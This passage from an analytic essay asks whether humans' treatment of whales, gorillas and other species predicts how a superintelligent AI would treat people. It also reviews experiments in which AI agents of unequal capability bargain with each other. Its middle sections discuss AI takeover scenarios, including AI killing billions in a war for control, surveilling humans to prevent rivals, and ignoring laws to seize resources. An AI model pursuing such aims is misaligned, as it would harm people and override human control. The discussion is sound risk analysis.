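Here $N_t$ is the number of whales in year $t$, $K$ is the number the habitat can support (27,200), $r$ is the maximum growth rate (about 8.8 per cent a year) and $C_t$ is the number whalers kill. When the population is about 60 per cent of $K$, growth peaks at about 1,000 whales a year. The whalers at South Georgia were catching twice that many. At its low point of 440, the population could add just 39 whales a year, so losing 190 to illegal Soviet whaling in 1967 was a serious setback.

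Zerbini and colleagues put the population at 93 per cent of its original size, with a plausible range of 73 to 100 per cent. An earlier official assessment estimated that it had recovered to only about 30 per cent by the mid-2000s, mainly because the assessment relied on an aerial survey that missed many whales. The new model gives 47 per cent for 2006.

In 1982 the International Whaling Commission, through which governments regulate whaling, voted to suspend all commercial hunting from the mid-1980s. The humpbacks' recovery didn't begin with this moratorium, because the commission had protected the species in the 1960s and nobody hunted this population after 1972. But illegal whaling had pushed several other populations dangerously low, and the moratorium probably discouraged whalers from returning once humpbacks were plentiful again.

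Protection hasn't worked everywhere. In 2016, *Whale, Whale, Everywhere* reported that the humpbacks of the Arabian Sea and Oceania were still endangered, with no observable recovery. The same moratorium covers Oceania's neighbouring population off eastern Australia, which was growing by about 11 per cent a year according to *New insights into prime Southern Ocean forage grounds*. Right whales have been legally protected since 1935, yet only a few hundred remain in the North Atlantic, where ships and fishing gear still kill them by accident, which a hunting ban doesn't prevent.

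### Why the hunting stopped

Whale catches first fell mainly because whales had become scarce, not because people wanted to protect them. By the end of the 1920s, humpbacks were so rare in the western South Atlantic that whalers could catch only dozens to a few hundred a year.

Cheap substitutes for whale oil don't explain much by themselves about why humans protected whales, either. Kerosene replaced whale oil in lamps during the nineteenth century, but the deadliest period of whaling came afterwards. Explosive harpoons and faster ships made whales easier to catch, and chemists created a new market by finding a way to harden the oil for margarine. By 1982, vegetable oils and petroleum products could replace whale oil in nearly all its uses, but the industry had also run short of whales.

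The moratorium passed by 25 votes to 7, with five abstentions. Most of the countries in favour had little or no commercial whaling left to give up, while Japan, Norway and the Soviet Union, which still had fleets, voted against. Norway resumed commercial whaling in 1993, and Japan left the commission in 2019 to do the same. Campaigners had made whales popular during the 1970s, and the concern they aroused helped close an industry that was already failing, though it is much less certain that it could have closed a thriving one.

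The whales also needed very little from people. Discover's *From 440 to 25,000* quotes Zerbini as saying that "once we left them alone, they grew back". People may soon have to give up more for them, because recovered humpbacks eat large amounts of krill, which fishing fleets also want.

### What rangers, vets and tourists did for gorillas

Leaving mountain gorillas alone would not have been enough to save them. They all live in two patches of forest, one covering 455 square kilometres in the Virunga mountains, where Rwanda, Uganda and the Democratic Republic of Congo meet, and the other covering 329 square kilometres in Uganda's Bwindi national park. *Social and ecological factors alter stress physiology of Virunga mountain gorillas* describes dense human settlement around both.

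The Virunga mountain gorilla population fell to 242 in 1981, then rose to 480 in 2010 and 604 at the next census, according to CGIAR's *Critically endangered mountain gorilla population grows despite threats to forest habitat* (2018). That is growth of about 2.7 per cent a year. In Bwindi, surveys found 400 gorillas in 2011 and at least 459 in 2018, bringing the world total to 1,063, according to UC Davis' *Mountain Gorilla Numbers on the Rise*. The IUCN moved mountain gorillas from "critically endangered" to "endangered" in 2018. The geneticist Katerina Guschanski cautioned in The Conversation's *We don't know how many mountain gorillas live in the wild* that the counts might still be inaccurate.

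The conservation programme IGCP (2025) announced another census of Bwindi. At the end of September 2026, a Ugandan wildlife official said preliminary data showed further growth, according to Xinhua's *Uganda's mountain gorilla population grows amid conservation efforts* (2026). The final results weren't ready but should be available soon.

The best evidence on what helped comes from *Extreme Conservation Leads to Recovery of the Virunga Mountain Gorillas* (Robbins, Gray and colleagues, 2011), which uses records from 1967 to 2008. Rangers patrolled the forest to stop poaching and clearing, which protected all the gorillas to some degree. Staff also guarded the groups that had become used to people through research or tourism every day, and vets treated these animals for snare wounds and lung infections. The groups that weren't used to people shrank by 0.7 per cent a year, while the closely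 guarded groups grew by 4.1 per cent. Over 40 years, 100 gorillas would become about 75 at the first rate and 500 at the second.

Nobody assigned gorillas to these groups at random, so the guarded ones may already have lived in safer parts of the forest. The difference is still large, and Robbins and colleagues estimated that veterinary care could explain up to 40 per cent of it.

Tourism gives people a financial reason to keep gorillas alive. Communities near the forests get a share of what visitors pay to see the gorillas, and the Ugandan official told Xinhua that conservationists encourage these communities to see gorillas as a livelihood. The other subspecies of eastern gorilla, which lives in the Congolese lowlands and sees few tourists, has declined sharply since the 1990s, though war there is at least as likely a cause as the lack of tourism.

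Tourists pay to see gorillas because they like them, much as riders pay to keep horses that no longer have work to do. A farmer near Bwindi may protect gorillas for the money, but that money comes in only because other people care about them. So human affection was behind much of the gorillas' protection, even though many of the people who protected them didn't have to feel it.

Protection did not get the gorillas more land. *Validating faecal glucocorticoid metabolite analysis in the Virunga mountain gorilla* reports that encounters between groups, which can kill males or infants, have become up to six times as common in some areas. Parasitic worm infections are also worse where gorillas are more crowded, and may now be limiting their numbers, according to *Ecological drivers of helminth infection patterns*. Habituation to people carries a risk too, because gorillas can catch human diseases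 from visitors. Russell uses the gorillas as an example of a species that lives at human discretion. So far, humans have given them guards, doctors and 784 square kilometres of land.

### What people spend on nature

Whales and gorillas are popular, so their protection may make people seem to care more about other species than they do. Spending is a broader measure. In February 2026, IPBES, an intergovernmental body that assesses biodiversity, published a report on business and nature. It estimates that $7.3 trillion went to activities that directly harmed nature in 2023, including about $2.4 trillion in harmful subsidies, according to Mongabay's *The business case for biodiversity* (2026). Conservation and restoration received roughly $220 billion, or 3 per cent as much. The UN Environment Programme gives the same $7.3 trillion figure and a ratio of 30 to 1, according to Eco-Business' *Harmful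 investments outpace nature protection by 30 to 1*.

The $7.3 trillion is mostly investment in things like energy, industry and raw materials, which harms nature as a side effect. The ratio therefore doesn't mean that people want to harm nature thirty times as much as they want to protect it. Some of the $220 billion protects nature for people's own benefit rather than out of affection, for example by restoring wetlands that reduce flooding. Spending also doesn't measure the kind of care that saved the humpbacks, since leaving a whale alone costs little.

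The figures show that care can be real, and large in absolute terms, while other aims outweigh it. World output in 2023 was about $105 trillion, so people spent about 0.2 per cent of it on conserving and restoring nature. Mongabay reports that since 1992 the stock of human-made capital per person has doubled, while natural capital has fallen by nearly 40 per cent.

### The case that slight kindness would be enough

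A superintelligence that spent one part in 500 of its resources on humans would be extremely generous. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano has argued that an AI could care far less than that and still keep humans alive. He thinks humans would collectively give much more than a millionth of their resources to helping weaker creatures get what they want. An AI that could expand into space might be able to keep humans alive and well with about a trillionth of its resources, so it could be a million times less kind than people and still spare them.

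Christiano argues that nobody has good grounds for confidence that an AI would lack kindness, though he doesn't claim that kindness is guaranteed. Humans are the only example so far of a highly intelligent species, and they have some kindness towards the powerless. Training would also put little pressure on an AI to lose a preference that uses only a trillionth of its resources.

Yudkowsky has explained human kindness as the product of many accidents. For example, human ancestors needed to trade favours, and they used empathy to predict each other's behaviour. He concludes that an AI is very unlikely to go through the same combination. Christiano instead argues from the same list that if several separate things each made humans a little kinder, another kind of mind could become kind through different causes. Possible causes in current AI systems include learning from an enormous amount of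 writing by people, who are often kind, and being rewarded by developers for treating users well.

The human writing that AI learns from includes the arguments that saved the whales, but also whalers' logbooks and many chicken recipes. An AI that treated people as people treat animals might protect a few humans in a reserve and farm the rest. Developers try to strengthen the kinder tendencies a model has learned, which gives AI an advantage over an average sample of human behaviour. But their tests, like Belyaev's tests of foxes, mostly show how a model treats people who still control it.

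Christiano himself finds one counterargument fairly compelling. Evolution shaped human kindness before people were clever enough to work out when kindness was against their interests, and has had little time since to remove it. But developers keep training AI systems as the systems become more capable, so kindness would eventually disappear if it were a handicap in enough of that training.

Sparing people may also require a larger sacrifice than the share of resources suggests, because an AI might lose time as well as sunlight by leaving Earth habitable. Christiano has accepted a rough estimate of a month's delay. That would matter little to a patient AI but might be a large loss to one racing rivals.

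Even with these arguments for kindness, Christiano put the chance that an AI takeover would kill billions of people at about 50 per cent. An AI could care slightly about humans and still kill them in a war for control or through very rapid industrial growth. It could also have other preferences about humans that conflict with their survival. He disagrees with Yudkowsky and Soares mainly about whether death would be close to certain.

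### Why Yudkowsky and Soares doubt it

Yudkowsky and Soares call the human wish to preserve nature "another weird contingent drive" in *Won't AI want to keep us happy and healthy*, from the online supplement to their book. They expect an AI to have different strange drives. Even if it did want to preserve nature, they argue, people might not like the results, because human conservation is selective. People campaign for pandas while the giant earwig and the gastric-brooding frog die out with little notice, and many would be glad to see malaria mosquitoes disappear.

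They also think that people with advanced enough technology would edit the nature they kept. Few would preserve the screwworm exactly as it is if they could make it numb its victims or lay its eggs in plants. An AI might likewise keep a new breed of humans without loneliness or music. Belyaev's foxes show that people already edit animals to suit themselves. Gorillas that tolerate tourists have also changed their behaviour, though much less.

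In *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, Yudkowsky and Soares grant for the sake of argument that an AI might spend a millionth or a billionth of the universe on "free people getting what they want". Depending on how it interpreted that phrase, the AI might grant every wish until somebody wished for the end of humanity, hold people to the values of the 2020s forever, or count nearly all animals as people and build a paradise for nematodes, the most numerous animals. They offer these examples not as predictions but to illustrate why caring a little about something resembling human welfare isn't the same as caring a little about human welfare.

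An AI interested in people as history might not keep them alive either. *Won't AI find us fascinating or historically important?* suggests it could keep preserved brains, or a digital record of where each person's atoms used to be. A museum can commemorate the whaling era with a skeleton and some harpoons, without keeping a live whale. Yudkowsky and Soares don't rule out survival, but in *So there's at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?* they consider it overwhelmingly more likely that everyone dies.

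The humpbacks suggest a partial answer to the problem of misinterpretation, because leaving a species alone is a simpler target than giving it what it wants. Humans could help whales just by no longer killing them, even though most people still don't know what whales want. An AI that left Earth and its sunlight alone would likewise avoid most of the disasters on Yudkowsky and Soares's list, which come from an AI that tries to grant people's wishes or manage their lives.

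But whales are easy to leave alone because they can't do anything to us. An AI that wanted to stop people from building a rival would have to watch them and limit what they did, even if it wished them well. In that respect, people would be more like the gorillas, whose protectors follow them around the forest every day. The AI would then have to decide which freedoms people could keep, and Yudkowsky and Soares's worry about interpretation would apply again.

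### Hinton's mothers and babies

Geoffrey Hinton, who compared people's future with the life of a chicken, has proposed that developers give AI a "maternal instinct". Rogelberg (2026) reports in *'Godfather of AI' says tech companies aren't concerned with the AI endgame* that Hinton expects a superintelligence to want to survive and gain more control, so he doesn't think people will be able to dominate it. He wants it to care about them instead, and says of that future, "They will be the mothers, and we will be the babies." A baby and its mother are the only case he can cite of a less intelligent being controlling a more intelligent one.

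Maternal care requires more than the slight kindness in Christiano's argument. A mother who devoted only a trillionth of her resources to her baby would be neglecting it. A baby also has some influence over its mother, which whales and gorillas don't have over humans. It can't force her to do anything, but when it cries, she usually feels a strong urge to respond.

Natural selection, not the baby, created that urge, because mothers who responded to their babies left more surviving children. An AI would have no genetic interest in humans, so developers would have to give it the instinct. That may be possible, since breeders produced affectionate foxes without repeating the whole history of dogs. But developers would need to make sure that the AI cared about people, and not just about whatever had triggered its care in training. A reed warbler will feed a cuckoo chick that has pushed her own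 eggs out of the nest, because an open, begging beak is enough to trigger her parental behaviour.

Maternal care has limits even in humans. A baby controls when its mother gets up at night, but not where the family lives or whether it gets vaccinated. Scarcity can overcome the bond between them, as it did when some foragers abandoned infants. Good mothers also want their children to grow up and make their own decisions, but an AI that cared for humans like a mother might never let them do so if they stayed much less capable than it was.

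In *The 'godfather of AI' says we're not just creating new beings* (Lichtenberg, 2026), the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus says that Hinton is wrong to call language models beings. He describes them as "interactive fiction" trained to predict the words of real beings. If Marcus is right, a model can't love anyone, but it might still reliably act to protect people, which is the part of motherhood that Hinton's proposal depends on. The harder problem would be knowing whether it would keep protecting them when its circumstances changed.

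Hinton complains that hardly anyone is working on AI that cares about people, because companies are racing to make AI more intelligent. He compares the race to the competition between groups that made human ancestors loyal to their own side and nasty to others. Egg farming is a closer precedent for losing a maternal instinct, because farmers bred that instinct out of hens to get more eggs. A company might likewise keep an AI's maternal instinct while customers liked it, and train it away if it interfered with the AI's work.

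## AI agents of unequal strength bargaining with each other

Researchers can repeat the same encounter between AI agents and change only the model on one side. They can't isolate the effect of capability this way in historical cases such as whaling. Bargaining over a price is a convenient test because every dollar the seller gains is a dollar the buyer loses.

The two sides still have something in common, since both usually want a deal. Suppose that a lamp is worth $8 to its owner and $20 to a buyer. At a price $p$ between those figures, their gains always add up to the same amount:

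$$(p - 8) + (20 - p) = 12$$

At $14, each side gains $6. A better negotiator might get the seller $17. The buyer would then gain only $3, which is still better than not buying the lamp.

### A market run by Claude agents

In December 2025, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, set up a week-long market for 69 of its employees, each with $100 to spend. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes how Claude first interviewed each employee for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to buy and sell, and at what prices. Claude agents then posted listings, haggled and closed deals on the messaging service Slack, without consulting anyone. The agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and the employees met afterwards to exchange the goods.

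That was one of four versions of the market run in parallel. In two of them, including the real one, every agent ran on Claude Opus 4.5, then Anthropic's most capable model. In the other two, each participant had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, the company's smallest model. Because the models were assigned at random and people's goods and instructions stayed the same across versions, a difference in results is good evidence that the model caused it. None of the animal cases offers such direct evidence that a gap in capability changes who gets what.

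People with Opus agents closed about two more deals each than people with Haiku agents. For the same item, an Opus seller got $2.68 more on average than a Haiku seller, and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less than a Haiku buyer. These differences are substantial, given that the median price was $12 and the mean was $20. Some gaps were much larger. One agent sold a lab-grown ruby for $65 when it ran on Opus and $35 when it ran on Haiku. Items offered by Opus agents were also about seven percentage points more likely to sell, but that difference narrowly missed statistical significance.

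If the two price effects simply add up, replacing Haiku with Opus on both sides would raise the price by only 23 cents ($2.68 − $2.45). So Opus's advantage on price came almost entirely from facing Haiku, the weaker model.

The agents chose their own trading partners, which makes the price estimates harder to interpret. Opus may have found keener buyers instead of haggling better with the same ones. These are different skills, though either would count as greater strength in the sense of getting one's way more often.

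Some participants told their agents to negotiate hard, while others wanted to seem nice to their colleagues. Aggressive sellers got about $6 more per item, but they had also named much higher asking prices in their interviews. Once Anthropic accounted for that, aggressive instructions had no significant effect on selling prices. They also didn't significantly change the chance of a sale or what buyers paid. Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026), a sequel in which employees' agents traded books, re-ran each market dozens of times with different models and instructions. There too, the model affected negotiating outcomes more than the instructions did.

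### Losses that people may not notice

After Project Deal, participants rated the fairness of individual deals from 1 to 7, where 4 meant that a deal favoured neither side. Deals by Opus agents averaged 4.05 and deals by Haiku agents 4.06. Participants also ranked the four bundles of purchases and sales their agents had made. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their Opus bundle and 11 their Haiku bundle.

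Anthropic concludes that people with the weaker model got worse deals without seeming to notice. That is plausible, but the survey is too small to confirm it. If people had no preference between the models, a split at least as uneven as 17 to 11 would still occur about a third of the time. With 28 people, only a split of 20 to 8 or wider would have been statistically significant, so the survey could easily have missed a moderate preference for Opus.

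The losses were also small. The average participant took part in five or six deals, so a disadvantage of $2 or $3 on each comes to about $14. People may have noticed the difference but cared more about which bike or book they ended up with.

Losses like these would be harder to detect in an ordinary market. The ruby's owner could compare $35 with $65 only because Anthropic ran the market several times. Normally a seller sees one price and never learns what a better agent would have got. Yet overpaying by $2.45 on a $20 purchase is a loss of 12 per cent, which would matter a great deal to a household that shopped this way all year.

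Belyaev's foxes were content with human company because people had bred them to want it. The Haiku users' wants hadn't changed, but they had little way of knowing how much more they could have had. A population steadily losing ground to more capable AI systems might sincerely report that each transaction seemed fair.

### Capability, patience and position

Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Automated but Risky Game*, also found that when older models haggled over cars, electronics and houses, the more capable ones generally got better prices, whether buying or selling. The seller's model mattered more than the buyer's. Changing the buyer's model against a GPT-3.5 seller moved the average discount by at most 2.6 percentage points, while changing the seller's model against a GPT-3.5 buyer moved it by up to 14.9.

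A cleaner comparison comes from Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*. They had a manufacturer's agent and a retailer's agent negotiate how many units the retailer would buy and for how much. Only the retailer knew whether demand was high or low. The agents took turns making offers for up to ten rounds, and neither earned anything without a deal. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and its smaller GPT-5-mini played both roles. The table shows the buyer's average share of the gains:

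| | GPT-5.2 buys | GPT-5-mini buys |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 sells | 37.9% | 35.2% |
| GPT-5-mini sells | 52.3% | 41.9% |

The more capable model took a larger share whether it was selling or buying. When it sold to the smaller model, it earned an average of $931, while the smaller model earned $680 selling to it. The more capable model got its larger share partly by holding out longer before agreeing.

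But the cost of delay mattered more than capability. The experimenters told both agents how quickly each side's profit would lose value. With a discount factor of $\delta$, a profit of $\pi$ agreed in round $t$ is worth

$$\delta^{\,t-1}\pi$$

A $100 profit that comes one round later is worth $90 to an agent with a discount factor of 0.9 but only $40 to an agent with a factor of 0.4, so the second agent has a strong reason to settle. In these GPT pairings, buyers took about 67 per cent of the gains when delay hurt the seller more, and about 26 per cent when it hurt the buyer more. That range of about 40 points is more than twice the 17-point range in the table.

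This seems to conflict with Project Deal, where instructions hardly mattered. The explanation is probably that telling an agent to be aggressive changes its manner, while a discount factor changes how much it loses by waiting, and here the other side also knew the discount factor. A party that loses little by waiting has an advantage even over a smarter one that loses a lot.

The order of moves can matter just as much. In *The Illusion of Rationality*, Ríos, Manrique and colleagues (2025) had AI agents play an ultimatum game, in which one agent proposes how to divide a sum and both get nothing if they can't agree. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro kept an average of 83.35 out of 100 when it proposed to the much weaker GPT-4.1 mini. Some of that comes from being the proposer, but Gemini also did noticeably better than other models in the same role. It also dominated a resource-exchange game when it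 moved first.

Capability predicts results less well when the models come from different companies. Alibaba's Qwen3-Max was among the most capable models that Liang and Xu tested, yet as a seller it kept only 27 per cent of the gains against its American rivals. *Before AI Agents Negotiate for Us* (2026) reports a tournament between language models and simpler rule-based and search programs, in which the language models lost to the two strongest programs in the large majority of comparisons. Evidently, a specialized negotiating program can beat a system that is far more capable overall.

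These exceptions matter for the precedent argument because predicting that the stronger optimizer will win is circular if "stronger" is defined as getting its way. The experiments avoid this by measuring capability separately, through a model's size or its results on other tasks. Capability measured this way helps, but it is only one source of bargaining power.

### Using what the other side wants

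A capable negotiator should be able to profit from knowing the other side's priorities. If a car buyer cares most about the warranty, the seller can offer a good one in exchange for a higher price. *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues, 2026) tested this with a car sale that had ten terms to settle. In some negotiations, one or both agents received a ranked list of the other's preferences. All the agents ran on Alibaba's Qwen3-235B, and the team repeated the experiment with DeepSeek-R1.

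The models' written reasoning identified the other side's priorities from the lists early and mostly correctly, but the models rarely used that information to bargain for something in return. When only the seller had a list, the buyer's average result rose by 0.069 and the seller's fell by 0.044, on a scale from 0 (no better than walking away) to 1 (ideal). The seller's loss could be chance, but the buyer's gain is more than three times its standard error. Sellers with a list mostly used it to please the buyer. Requiring agents to state before each offer what they would give and what they would ask for in return didn't make the deals more efficient.

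Newer models seem better at exploiting information about the other side's values. *Who Should Know What?* (Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues, November 2026) reports on ten models that traded two kinds of goods. It counts "extractive" counteroffers, which raise the proposer's gain but reduce both the other side's gain and the total. In markets where the second agent had more scope for extraction, OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol made 0.63 of these per negotiation when the agents knew only how the other side ranked the goods, and 1.50 when they knew the exact values. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 went from 0.63 to 1.13. With GPT-6 Sol on both sides, knowing the exact values raised the second agent's gain by 11 per cent of the maximum total and cut the first agent's by 22.5 per cent.

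Progress in AI may not be the whole explanation, because these agents had exact values while the car sellers had only rankings. Models also responded differently. Exact values helped both sides when Claude Sonnet 5 traded with itself.

Most of these tests pair a model with a copy of itself, so they show how models use information but not how a capability gap affects the outcome. They also show that equally capable agents can get very unequal results. When two copies of xAI's Grok 4.7 bargained over a single item for up to six messages and knew each other's limits, the seller took 98.7 per cent of the gains if it spoke first and 17.4 per cent if it spoke second. Whoever spoke first could also make the last offer, which the other had to accept or reject.

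Harder bargaining sometimes left less for everyone. In simulated auctions, Erdogan and colleagues found that exact information led Claude Opus 5.5 agents to ask for more as sellers and offer less as buyers. Many trades that would have benefited both sides then fell through, and the agents' combined gains dropped from 94.6 to 64.1 per cent of the maximum.

### What the right to refuse protects

In all these experiments, the weaker agent could refuse the deal. However capable the seller is, it can't charge more than $20 for the lamp if the buyer knows what the lamp is worth and is free to leave. The most the buyer can lose is the gain from trading. Current models don't usually take all of that gain from the other side. *E-Commerce Bench* (2026), which has models run a simulated online shop for a year, found that none bargained suppliers down to cost. The best, Claude Opus 4.7, kept 81 per cent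 of the available range, while accepting the first quote would have secured 50 per cent.

The right to refuse is less useful to an agent that can't recognize a bad deal. Liang and Xu told their agents to reject any contract that would lose money. The most capable model from each company always obeyed when it negotiated with a copy of itself, but among the least capable models, 19.2 per cent of negotiations ended in a contract that lost money for one side. Zhu and colleagues found that some buyers' agents exceeded their users' budgets. People could be in a similar position if a much more capable AI offered them agreements whose consequences they couldn't work out, and their consent would then be weak evidence that they had gained anything.

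Being able to refuse a deal also protects people only to the extent that they can manage without it. Project Deal's participants could keep their snowboards and their $100 if they refused a trade. But people who depended on an AI for food or electricity might accept terrible terms because going without would be worse. Comparative advantage doesn't guarantee acceptable terms either, and it didn't save horses whose work was worth less than their feed.

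Outside rules also protected the weaker agents. Anthropic controlled the market, and no agent could take a bike without the owner's agreement. Anthropic notes that it didn't make the market especially competitive or adversarial. Companies can also restrain the stronger side directly. *Les agents IA négocient à votre place* (Loupia, 2026) reports that Anthropic has been asking law firms how they defend a client without crushing the other party.

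Project Deal is closer to a future in which people and AI systems trade under laws that both have to obey than to how humans have treated other species. Oil-palm companies, for example, never needed the orangutans' agreement to clear a forest. Even in Project Deal, the side with the weaker agent did worse. An AI powerful enough to ignore the laws could take what it wanted without bargaining.

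## What decided the cases, and how AI compares

The bargaining agents are the last of the eight cases. Two of the cases each cover two species that fared differently, so the table has ten rows.

| Weaker side | What it aimed at | What happened | How it happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural selection (contraception) | Genes that leave more descendants | People have far fewer children than they could | People satisfy the drives that selection gave them without the births |
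| Orangutans | Fruit, mates, somewhere to sleep | Borneo lost at least half its orangutans in 16 years | People wanted the same land, and some hunted the apes |
| Chickens | Roaming, nesting, brooding | Numbers reached the tens of billions, but most birds live indoors | Farmers found substitutes for the birds' own behaviour |
| Farm foxes | Distance from people | Their descendants seek people out | Breeders chose which foxes had young |
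| Horses | Grazing, rest, other horses | American farm herds shrank by nearly 90 per cent in 45 years | Engines did the same work more cheaply |
| Screwworms | Wounds to lay eggs in | The fly vanished from North America, then returned | Sterile males wiped it out, and later the barrier failed |
| Bacteria | Growth and division | Resistant strains still kill over a million people a year | Mutation and gene sharing keep pace with new drugs |
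| Humpback whales | Krill and safe breeding grounds | One population is close to its original size | Whalers ran short of whales, and governments then banned the hunt |
| Mountain gorillas | Forest, food, a stable group | Numbers are growing on a small area of land | Guards, vets and money from tourists |
| Less capable AI agents | A good price for their users | Their users got slightly worse deals | Stronger agents bargained better, but nobody had to accept |

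People are far more intelligent than every animal and microbe in the table, so intelligence alone can't explain why humpbacks recovered while orangutans declined. Human brains also didn't change between the years when whalers killed humpbacks and the years when governments protected them. Intelligence helps explain how people gained so much power over other species, but how they used that power depended on other things.

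### What separated the outcomes

A rough inequality brings most of these other things together. Overriding a weaker party pays when

$$g > u + k + r$$

where $g$ is what the stronger party gains by doing it, $u$ is what the weaker party is worth to it as things stand, $k$ is how much it cares about the weaker party, and $r$ is what it must spend to overcome resistance. In the invented example of the farmer with the better tractor, selling the horse saved 80 cents a day in feed and stabling, and the horse's work was worth 62.5 cents. The horse couldn't resist. A farmer who was fond enough of it to give up 17.5 cents a day would have kept it.

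The stronger side's gain from harming the weaker depends mostly on how much their needs overlap. A palm grower who clears a forest gains the whole income from the land, while a logger who takes only the valuable trees would gain little by removing the apes. By the 1980s, hardly anyone had much to gain from killing a humpback whale.

A weaker party's usefulness protects only the traits that make it useful. Farmers keep enormous numbers of hens for their eggs, but a hen's wish to sit on her eggs is of no use to the farmer and interrupts laying, so farmers override it.

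Human care decided the outcome for gorillas and for horses that no longer work. It helped most where people had to give up little, as with the whales, and much less where they had to give up farmland. How fast a species adapts affects $r$. Bacteria raise $r$ every time they evolve resistance to a drug, but screwworms had no comparable defence against sterile males.

If one party can shape the other, it can change the inequality. Fox breeders bred out the fear that made foxes resist, and chicken breeders made the birds more useful. Contraception shows how this influence can fail. Natural selection shaped human drives, but it works too slowly to revise them each time people invent something.

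Nobody can measure all four quantities in the same unit, and most people who override an animal's aims never weigh them. Someone who clears a forest may think only about the income and never about the apes, so care for the apes has no effect on the decision. The inequality also treats the rules as fixed. In Anthropic's market, no agent could take a bicycle by force, so a stronger agent could gain only what the other side would agree to.

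### When an analogy is evidence

In 1785 the philosopher Thomas Reid argued that other planets might have life because, like Earth, they orbit the Sun and turn on an axis, and several have moons. These similarities are real, but they are weak evidence of life. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) uses Reid's argument and others like it to examine what separates a good analogy from a bad one. Counting similarities doesn't work. "Has the same colour as" and "is the same length as" have the same logical structure, but the fact that swans of the same colour gather in flocks gives us no reason to expect lines of equal length to gather in groups.

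The philosopher Mary Hesse proposed a stricter test in 1966. The features that the two cases share must be causally connected to the result in the familiar case, and nothing essential to that connection can be known to be missing from the new case. For example, physicists once modelled heat as a flowing fluid, but the analogy failed Hesse's test once they discovered that heat, unlike a fluid, isn't conserved. Paul Bartha's 2010 version requires a clear link between the shared features and the result in the familiar case, and some reason to think the same link could hold in the new one.

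The encyclopedia describes Hesse's demand for a known cause as slightly too strict. In 1749 Benjamin Franklin listed twelve properties that lightning shares with the electricity in his laboratory, such as its colour and its crooked path. He predicted that metal points would attract lightning, as they attracted electricity. He knew of no mechanism connecting the twelve properties to this thirteenth one, but they went together so regularly that the guess was reasonable. "Let the experiment be made," he wrote. Often an analogy can show only that an idea deserves investigation, not how probable the idea is.

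A closer resemblance can weaken an argument from analogy. Microbes live in the frozen lakes of Antarctica, which suggests that simple life might exist on Mars. Mars today resembles Antarctica more closely than the warmer Mars of 3.5 billion years ago did, but cold makes life less likely, so the ancient planet is the more likely place for it. Care plays a similar role in the precedent argument because it makes harm less likely. An AI that was fond of some weaker creatures, as humans are, would match the human record more closely but would probably be less dangerous to people.

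### Testing both halves of the precedent

Humans harmed other species when they had the power to take something, gained by taking it, cared little about the loss and met little resistance. For this half of the precedent argument, an AI's fluency in human language matters only if it affects one of those four conditions. The argument assumes the AI has the power. How much it would gain by displacing people depends on how much it wants and how soon it could get resources elsewhere. Nobody knows how much it would care. People could probably put up strong resistance to a weak AI but little to a superintelligence.

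None of the four conditions is known to be missing from a future superintelligence, so this half of the precedent is a reason to take the danger seriously. It doesn't establish how likely the danger is, because whether two of the conditions would hold is largely unknown.

The eight cases add less support than their number suggests, because people are the stronger party in seven of them. Textbooks say that several analogies with the same conclusion are stronger than one, but these seven all show how a single species treats others. Humans need farmland, compete for status and have a soft spot for animals with expressive faces, and nobody can remove those traits to see what intelligence would do without them. The precedent argument assumes that the gap in power and the conflict of targets decided the outcomes, rather than anything peculiar to humans, and seven cases with the same stronger party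 can't confirm that. In the eighth case an AI is the stronger party, but it operated under human rules.

As Carlsmith points out, people, unlike chimpanzees, can steer what they build. This is important because it lowers the chance that an AI will have aims that conflict with human ones. That ability would help much less if an AI with conflicting aims did gain more power than people. Having built the AI would not protect them, just as having been produced by natural selection does not stop people from using the pill.

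The evolution case has a different cause from the other-species case, so it needs a separate test. Selection favoured genetic success but produced creatures that want other things. One explanation is that selection acts on results regardless of motive, so any motive that worked in the ancestral environment could spread. AI training often rewards results too, so the analogy holds if this explanation is right. Another explanation is that the mismatch came from an arrangement peculiar to evolution, in which brains learn over a lifetime but selection changes only genes. If that is right, the analogy mostly fails.

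### Pope's case against the evolution precedent

Quintin Pope, an alignment researcher, made the fullest case for the second explanation in 2023. He was responding to the prediction of a "sharp left turn", in which an AI's abilities suddenly improve, as human abilities did, and the methods that kept it safe stop working.

His explanation of the human leap starts with death. A wolf learns throughout its life, but on Pope's account that learning dies with the wolf, and only genes reach the next generation. However fast each wolf learns, the species can improve no faster than selection changes its genes. Humans found a way round this by teaching. Pope assumes, conservatively in his view, that a brain adjusts itself twice a second. Over a generation of 20 years that comes to

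$$2 \times 60 \times 60 \times 24 \times 365 \times 20 \approx 1.26 \times 10^9$$

adjustments, while selection makes one. Even if culture keeps only one ten-thousandth of what each generation learns, human knowledge would then advance about 100,000 times as fast as human genes. The leap therefore required no sudden improvement in brains. An immense amount of learning had always gone to waste, and culture began to save some of it.

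AI developers have no such wasted learning to draw on, because they put most of their computing power into one large training run and keep what the model learns. Pope points out that OpenAI could predict some of GPT-4's abilities from models that used at most a thousandth of the computing power, so it had little reason to test many designs at full scale. Researchers have tried nesting one learning process inside another. In one well-known method, the inner process used 10 to 40 times as much computing power as the outer one, far less than a billion times as much. Later work removed almost all of the inner process and got about the same performance.

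Pope says a developer could repeat evolution's conditions only by building an inner learner whose objective left out human values, giving it billions of times more optimization power than the outer process, and letting it run without supervision. He compares evolution to a carmaker whose cars explode because it fitted landmines as hubcaps, where the only lesson for other carmakers is not to do the same.

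For the same reason, he dismisses contraception as evidence about an AI's goals. The brain never rewarded people for genetic fitness itself, so we shouldn't expect them to pursue it. He also rejects the idea that evolution trained modern city dwellers for life on the savannah. Each person learns from birth, so someone who grows up in a city has had different training from someone who grew up foraging.

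### Replies to Pope

Pope's figures are counts of steps and don't account for their size. One round of selection tests a whole population at once, while one adjustment in a brain may record almost nothing, so the 100,000 is not a measured speed. But culture can clearly change much faster than genes. In Iceland, schooling expanded enormously even as the genetic score for education fell slightly.

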